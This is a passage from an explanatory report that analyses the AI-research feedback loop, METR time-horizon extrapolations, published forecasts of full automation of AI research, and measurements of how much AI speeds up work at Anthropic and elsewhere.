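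For the last term, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It gives a value of about 6.5, meaning that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Nobody has measured the middle term properly, so they calculated how large it would have to be for each improvement to lead to another of the same size. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. At that value, a model that scores one point higher would raise research productivity by 15%, which would raise efficiency by 15% and make the next model about one point better again.

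The available data suggest a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

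Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. At 9%, each point of improvement leads to a further 0.6 points, which lead to another 0.35, and so on, so one point gained from more chips or human ideas eventually becomes about 2.4 points. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration can still more than double the effect of other inputs, but it can't replace them.

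The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on what employees said about their own productivity, and employees supply only part of the research effort. But it is also an average, which could hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last five, the recent gain would be about 15% a point, right at the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would already exceed. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the data, but different published inputs can reverse it.

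### Whether the loop is five to ten times too weak

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If the loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, his estimate puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, compared with almost 0.6 in the calculation above.

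According to Noahpinion's later summary, Naam assumed that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each gain in capability would speed up research by less than the one before. Naam also assumed that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and that there was no sign yet of progress accelerating.

Naam's figure is not extreme. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Replacing the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' formula with those numbers gives a loop strength between 0.14 and 0.28, which is about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Much of the disagreement about the current loop may be about which productivity estimate to believe.

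The best reply to Naam is that the loop should get stronger as AI does more of the research. In one version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues set the middle term equal to the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that they put at 0.15 to 0.3. This number measures how much a more capable model adds compared with running more copies. With their other values, the strength of the loop depends on the share as follows:

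| Share of research spending on running AI researchers | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 to 2.0 |

If a company devotes 10% of its research spending to AI systems that do research, its feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to speed itself up, which matches Naam's estimate. The gap could close without any conceptual breakthrough if those systems came to account for most of the spending. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though it may have started from almost nothing.

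This reply shows that the gap measured by Naam's factor won't necessarily take long to close, but not that it will close. The 0.15 to 0.3 range comes from outdated studies of different tasks, and a company that still needs experiments can't spend its whole budget on AI researchers. If it spends 50%, the loop is at best barely strong enough to speed itself up.

Dwarkesh Patel replies differently, arguing, as Noahpinion also describes, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models improved very quickly because they could practise on problems with checkable answers. He expects an AI system as good as the best researchers to do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person. If he is right, the jump at full automation would be huge. But we can infer little from extra labour about how quickly new ideas get harder to find, so r could still be below 1 afterwards.

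Naam expects AI systems to improve themselves autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### Loops that include money and chips

The analysis so far has mostly held the company's chips fixed to isolate the effect of software. But a company with better models can earn more, raise more from investors and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can make improvement speed itself up even when software alone can't. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers AI that designs better chips and helps to manufacture them.

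These loops could relieve the shortage of compute for experiments and large training runs, but they are slower because they require building factories, data centres and power supplies. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Growth in spending on compute also makes acceleration harder to interpret. Two months after Naam wrote that there was no sign of acceleration, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions critics who replied that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster. If that spending caused the speed-up, progress would slow again once spending grew less quickly. The speed-up could last, though, if better models kept bringing in enough money to sustain the growth in spending.

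## Estimating when it might happen

Forecasters estimate when full automation will happen mainly by extending a trend, modelling the steps towards automation, asking experts, or using the developers' own targets. The dates they gave in 2026 range from early 2027 to after 2050. Much of this spread arises because they are predicting different events, though they also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

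### What a time horizon measures

The trend that forecasters extend most often is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the estimates, which METR produces in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task.
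2. The model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, so that the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly the model's success falls off.

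*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and wants to see horizons at 95% or 99%. A curve through METR's two values for Mythos Preview has a k of about 0.84, which puts the model's 95% horizon at roughly half an hour. By the same curve, the model would already complete about one in eight tasks that take a person a month. Both figures assume that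 the curve is accurate far from the tasks that METR tested most heavily.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the time left until models reach it is

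doubling time × log₂(167 / current horizon)

The target is 3.4 doublings away from 16 hours and 5.7 from 3.1 hours. The dates below use METR's May 2026 values as their starting point.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50% success | 300 days (March 2027) | 440 days (July 2027) | 665 days (March 2028) |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | 510 days (September 2027) | 750 days (May 2028) | 1,130 days (June 2029) |

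Errors in the starting horizon have a fairly small effect on these dates. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons, lowering them by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, which delays the dates by one to two months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, shifting the dates by three and a half to eight months.

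Errors for a single model can be larger. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress even at the fastest pace.

Choosing the wrong doubling time causes a larger error. The estimates in the slowest and fastest columns are a year apart at 50% success and 20 months apart at 80%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the uncertainty is mainly about which past period the future will resemble. The doubling time itself could be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, but testing for this bias would require more data from METR.

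*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow to seven-month doublings again during 2026 or 2027. It attributes the faster pace since 2024 largely to companies rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning, which they can't keep multiplying once it takes up a sizable fraction of all compute. The slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of METR's latest results, in which some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

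Others expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to manage tasks of several months. If the first doubling took 131 days and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the 750 days in the table would shrink to about 600. The horizon would become infinite after about three and a half years, for the same mathematical reason as in the simple model with r above 1.

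A commenter on Todd's essay replied that people don't learn this way. A junior developer who gets good at building a feature over several weeks is not then ready to direct a million-line project for years. The reply is persuasive about large projects, where much of the work is deciding what to build, but weaker for long tasks made up of many similar short ones.

The 80% row calls for extra caution because METR fitted those doubling times to 50% horizons. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% horizons had moved together for years, but the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly. They suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% values. If so, the top row's dates are too early.

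### Why the newest models are harder to measure

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

One difficulty is that METR has been running out of tasks that are hard for models. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When a model solves nearly everything, the few longest tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, and METR warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. The November update therefore includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. But long tasks are hard to time, and where nobody had completed a task in the older set, METR had to estimate how long it would take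 a person.

Estimates are also difficult because much of the remaining work has no automatic score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are hard to convert into hours. A person might design an evaluation in a week, but if a model fails to design a useful one, this doesn't mean that its horizon is under a week, since it may do other week-long tasks well.

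Readers can adjust the table for a newer starting horizon by moving every date in a row one doubling time earlier for each doubling of the starting value.

### Whether month-long tasks amount to full automation

A model that completed month-long tasks at 80% success would be extremely useful to an AI company, but the extrapolation doesn't show whether it could replace the researchers. Forecasters have set a much higher threshold even for automating coding alone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that this would require an 80% horizon of one year.

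A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 9.3 doublings from 3.1 hours. Depending on the doubling time, models would reach that horizon in August 2028, September 2029 or May 2031. But the one-year requirement is a judgement, and Kokotajlo had put it at three years until Opus 4.6 impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

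METR's older tasks also differ from research in ways that making them longer wouldn't fix. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score all the tasks, none involves working with other agents, few require economy with a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. A researcher's work planning a large training run at an AI company differs from these tasks in all four ways. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing about large-scale automation from the benchmark. That goes too far, because a model that couldn't complete a well-specified day-long task would be a poor candidate to run a research programme, so progress on such tasks is evidence that one obstacle is shrinking.

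akiranin also discusses a critic of Jack Clark's forecast, Arun Rao, who points to ProgramBench, a benchmark that asks a model to recreate entire pieces of complex software. Every model had completed 0% of its tasks. akiranin replies that the best model already managed nearly all parts of most tasks, and that AI has repeatedly gone from failing an "impossible" benchmark to nearly perfect scores within a few model generations. That is a fair reply about benchmarks, though it doesn't address work that nobody has managed to turn into one.

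Full automation might also be possible with agents that can't complete month-long tasks. A company can divide research into shorter pieces and have agents check one another's work, as Drexler suggested. Agents would then need a time horizon only as long as the longest piece that can't be usefully divided, and nobody has measured how long that is.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam objects that the charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in late 2026 about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that on real work, models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools.

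For comparison, he estimates what METR's chart would show for the same models, based on METR's sample, in which five extra points on Epoch AI's capabilities index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimated horizons are roughly six to nine hours, which is 33 times longer than OpenAI's real figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published the original AI 2027 scenario in 2025. That scenario overestimates the real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

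Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are generally skilled, while an expert who knows the codebase can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Converting the index to a horizon may also give too high a figure. Before METR measured Mythos Preview, Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours, and METR then found 3.1 hours. Some of Naam's gap may therefore be between the index and METR's tests rather than between the tests and real work.

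But if his figures are exactly right, AI systems are 9.3 doublings away from a month of work, starting from 16 minutes in October 2026. At METR's doubling times, they would reach that level in early 2029, early 2030 or late 2031. These dates are 16 to 28 months later than those in the 80% row of the earlier table. That delay is large for someone planning for 2027 but small compared with the disagreement among experts.

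Naam's more important claim is therefore that real task lengths are also growing more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the charts would predict, so the gap is widening.

Yet OpenAI's data look different at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. If it fell by as much again when task length next doubled, agents would succeed on about 24% of tasks of eight to 16 hours. The length of task they complete about a quarter of the time would then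 have quadrupled in seven months, doubling every three and a half months, which is close to METR's pace.

This calculation is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, but it suggests that agents' reach has been growing quickly while their reliability on short tasks has not. Reach may be enough for assisted research, because a person can discard the failures. Full automation also needs reliability, or at least agents that notice when they have failed. Naam is right that nobody should read today's charts as describing work inside AI companies, but his evidence for slow growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

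OpenAI's averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code to run finished models. Full automation depends on the last kind of work to be automated, so a date estimated from a horizon averaged over all tasks will tend to be too early.

### Modelling the steps to automation

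A model of the steps can include things that a trend line leaves out, such as feedback from AI research to AI progress. The forecaster has to assume what the steps are, how much each one requires, and how strongly they affect one another.

The AI Futures Project has the best-known model of this kind. The model estimates how much effective compute (training compute, with better algorithms counted as extra chips) an Automated Coder would need, and projects when a company will have it. It then projects later milestones, taking into account how automation speeds up progress along the way. A METR researcher has published a simplified version, which METR (2026) mentioned in its February progress report.

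The model first used time horizons to set the requirement. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added a method based on coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. For example, if AI now makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, uplift minus 1 is 0.5, and the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast as they would be without AI. The forecaster extends this trend until uplift matches that of an Automated Coder. With this method, the forecaster doesn't have to choose a time horizon, but must choose a level of uplift and trust measurements of it.

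The forecasts have moved a long way in a year. In April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's doubling time looked shorter and partly because he lowered the time horizon he thought was required. At his estimate of four months per doubling, lowering the requirement from three years to one year brings the date forward by about six months if the doubling time stays constant. Some of the revision therefore came from him changing his mind about what automation requires rather than from faster measured progress.

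Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing roughly twice as fast as before. They forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

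They checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its ability to choose good experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
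| A toy model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software alone can drive an explosion | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data about one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress came mainly from an unusual increase in spending, or if its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are wrong for the same reason.

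A further problem with the last row is that keeping only the runs that predicted the estimated speed-up means keeping the model's most extreme ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, but in August even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Keeping only those runs is reasonable if the model is sound and its parameters were off, but if the model itself is wrong, they may be wrong about 2027 as well. The forecasters tried to find out where they had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

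The group has also graded its earlier work, AI 2027, which described a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 and made many numerical predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on those measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July they revised this to about 75%.

Dividing the scenario's intervals by the pace of progress gives new dates. In the scenario, the takeoff starts about 21 months after publication in April 2025 and finishes 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these intervals become 32 and 51 months, which gives Lifland and Kokotajlo's range of late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they become 28 and 44 months, or August 2027 to December 2028. The calculation assumes that the scenario runs late by a constant factor, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected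 slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

By November, Lifland and colleagues were saying that the acceleration due to AI was five months *ahead* of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the grading, which covers many quantities, including benchmark scores, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress. The November comparison is also more uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by a pace anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate.

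### Asking experts

Surveys can draw on knowledge that charts don't contain, but they assume that people who know AI well can also forecast it and that they all understand the question in the same way. The largest survey of AI researchers suggests that they don't all understand it in the same way. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so dates 69 years apart can't both be good forecasts. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date from a similar survey the year before.

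The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

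It would be easy to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the year is conditional on AGI arriving this century. By the formula p × F, the chance is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

so it is nearer 40% than 50%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when F reaches 0.625, some time after 2050.

Even the 40% is rough, because both inputs are medians across people, and the median of a product is generally not the product of the medians. Suppose that three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of ever arriving this century. Between them, they also put 90%, 50% and 30% of that on dates before 2050. How these numbers pair up affects the result:

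| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Median chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 95% × 90% = 86% | 80% × 30% = 24% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 25% |
| Another pairing | 95% × 50% = 48% | 80% × 90% = 72% | 50% × 30% = 15% | 48% |

The median inputs are 80% and 50% in both cases, but the median expert's chance is 25% in one and 48% in the other. To get an exact figure, the surveyors would have to multiply each expert's answers together and then take the median of the results.

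The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move its dates earlier, though doing well on benchmarks is easier than outperforming most professionals in every office job.

In July 2026, the community on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second, harder question includes a long adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the AI from a person, and assembling a model car from instructions. An AI system could fully automate AI research without being able to assemble the car.

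Experts also influence one another. The views of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed split roughly by employer, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes those most worried about AI takeover as a small community. When several of them shortened their timelines in November, they were largely reacting to the same METR report, so their revisions are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be. Mother Jones also reported that even in this community, the consensus was that the most extreme risks were probably a few years away rather than a few months.

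### Reading developers' targets

Developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models and their plans for compute. Treating their targets as forecasts assumes that the companies are trying to predict rather than to motivate staff or impress investors. Targets also rarely come with probabilities. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could think the chance of meeting that target is 80% or 20%.

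The company also decides whether it has met the target. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. The term "researcher" is even more open to interpretation. A target can also lapse for reasons unrelated to ability. In November, OpenAI wrote that its reports on research acceleration should not be read as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

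Clark's forecast is more useful because it is a probability. His position at Anthropic gives him good information but also a stake in the answer. He wrote that he reached this view "reluctantly" and from publicly available information, so outsiders can check his reasoning.

### The forecasts compared

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence | Late 2027 to mid-2029, at 65% of AI 2027's pace |
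| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Clark, 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
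| Todd, spring 2026 | Something like AGI and an intelligence explosion | 3–4 years on trend, 1–2 with acceleration |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 80% before 2100, about 40% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
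| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2116 |

Only the Superhuman AI Researcher, Clark's system and perhaps OpenAI's automated researcher would come close to full automation of AI research. Their forecast dates fall between 2027 and the end of 2028, but the forecasts come from two companies and a group that expects very rapid change. The broad surveys give much later dates for much broader events, so they don't directly contradict the earlier forecasts. Someone could expect full automation of AI research in 2028 and AGI in 2050 if they also expected the automated researchers to take decades to finish the remaining work. That view would be natural if r is well below 1, or if jobs outside AI research depend on skills that are slow to learn.

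The surveys also predate METR's November report, which led the AI Futures forecasters to shift their estimates by a year or more. A new round of the institute's survey would help show whether people who did not already expect an early takeoff find the report persuasive.

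## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasts of full automation in 2027 or 2028 depend heavily on how much AI is speeding up AI research now. Forecasters want to know the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period, and how much of it AI has caused. Nobody can observe AI's contribution directly, because there is no second Anthropic doing the same research without Claude for comparison, so forecasters rely on measurements that are easier to make. The table lists these measurements from least to most direct, and each can rise without the one below it rising.

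| Measurement | Recent figure | What can break before the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | Over 80% at Anthropic, May 2026 | AI may add code that nobody needed |
| Output per person | 8 times as much code per day at Anthropic, spring 2026 | More code may not mean that useful work gets finished sooner |
| Time saved on real tasks | 4% to 18% in METR's trial of late 2025 | People may save time on tasks that weren't holding research up |
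| Share of research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic, August 2026 | The remaining work may set the pace |
| Pace of capability gains | Roughly doubled at Anthropic by October 2026 | More compute or a new method may be the cause |

### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic reports that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026 (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

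The share of code written by AI can rise without engineers getting more done. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and a model then adds 400 lines of extra tools and charts. AI now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer's own output hasn't changed. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they add to the shared codebase.

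The objection has some force, since Anthropic's figure counts only code that the company accepted. Accepted code may still be unneeded, but it is a better guide than code that merely passes automatic tests. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in a version of the SWE-bench benchmark.

Even if all the code is useful, writing it is only part of the job. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI does 80% of it instantly, the same work takes 60% as long (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6), so the researcher is about 1.7 times as fast. If AI did all the coding instantly, the researcher would be twice as fast.

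### What eight times as much code implies

Researchers can change what they work on when code takes less effort to produce, so output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The ratio had been 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026. If people had written a fifth of the second-quarter code by hand, they would have been typing 1.6 times as much as in 2021–2024. That is hard to believe, so AI probably wrote well over 80% of the code.

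Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold rise implies about researcher uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work at everything to match the benefit of AI. The simplest version of the model is

U = Mᵝ

where U is researcher uplift, M is the increase in code output, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI helps only with code.

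It also assumes a particular relation between code and other work, such as thinking and talking to colleagues. Extra code might instead be nearly useless without more of the other work, or it might largely replace that work. Kwa tested both possibilities by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one kind of work can more easily replace the other.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
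|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes, because researchers can produce eight times as much code either by coding very fast for a small part of the week or by coding somewhat faster for most of it. The choice of β affects the uplift much more. Kwa keeps β at 0.5 for simplicity, but the formula gives 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if it is 0.7.

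Each line of code may also be worth less than before. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for tasks on which they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that central estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold. Kwa's more cautious model, in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, then gives an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Staff may also write code of little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

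Kwa still thinks uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2 and that 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate. A colleague, Nate Rush, thinks this relies too much on one metric and that the increase in real code might be closer to 2.5-fold. That would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive by the simple formula. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by having people judge samples of old and new code, but outsiders can't.

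Researcher uplift is also larger than the research speed-up, since AI research needs compute as well as labour. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and Rush's figure by about 1.3.

### Asking the staff

In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was that AI had made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is unclear what this means. On one straightforward reading, AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. By Greenblatt's formula, that would more than double the pace of research. But in April Anthropic described its acceleration as well short of a doubling, so either the formula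 is wrong or the company didn't take the fourfold figure literally.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff gave even higher estimates in informal polls in October, with gains of up to 12 times, and that METR considered these very weak evidence. Staff had answered with little effort, and an individual's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that it made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, looking back, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group it studied. METR suspects this is because they had in mind its earlier findings that people judge such gains badly.

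### Timing people with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

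The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools and people's skill in using them have improved. But these developers also overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4, and that kind of error is still relevant to every staff survey. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.4 gives about 2.8, though there is no reason to expect the error to be the same size at Anthropic.

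Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If, for example, AI halves the time for a third of equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, it saves 17% overall, but a trial in which developers withhold that third will find no saving. Developers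 who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

A newer design avoids asking people to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Because everyone had the same task, participants couldn't choose tasks that suited AI. But the design measures the benefit of one model over the other, so estimating the total benefit of using AI would require further comparisons.

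Saving time on a task may do little for research. METR distinguishes between gains on the tasks people used to do, gains on the tasks they do now, and gains in the value of their work. Suppose making charts took a tenth of a researcher's week and AI makes it 20 times as fast. If the researcher makes the same number of charts as before, they save just under a tenth of the week. If they make 20 times as many, they may report an enormous gain, although few of the extra charts are worth having.

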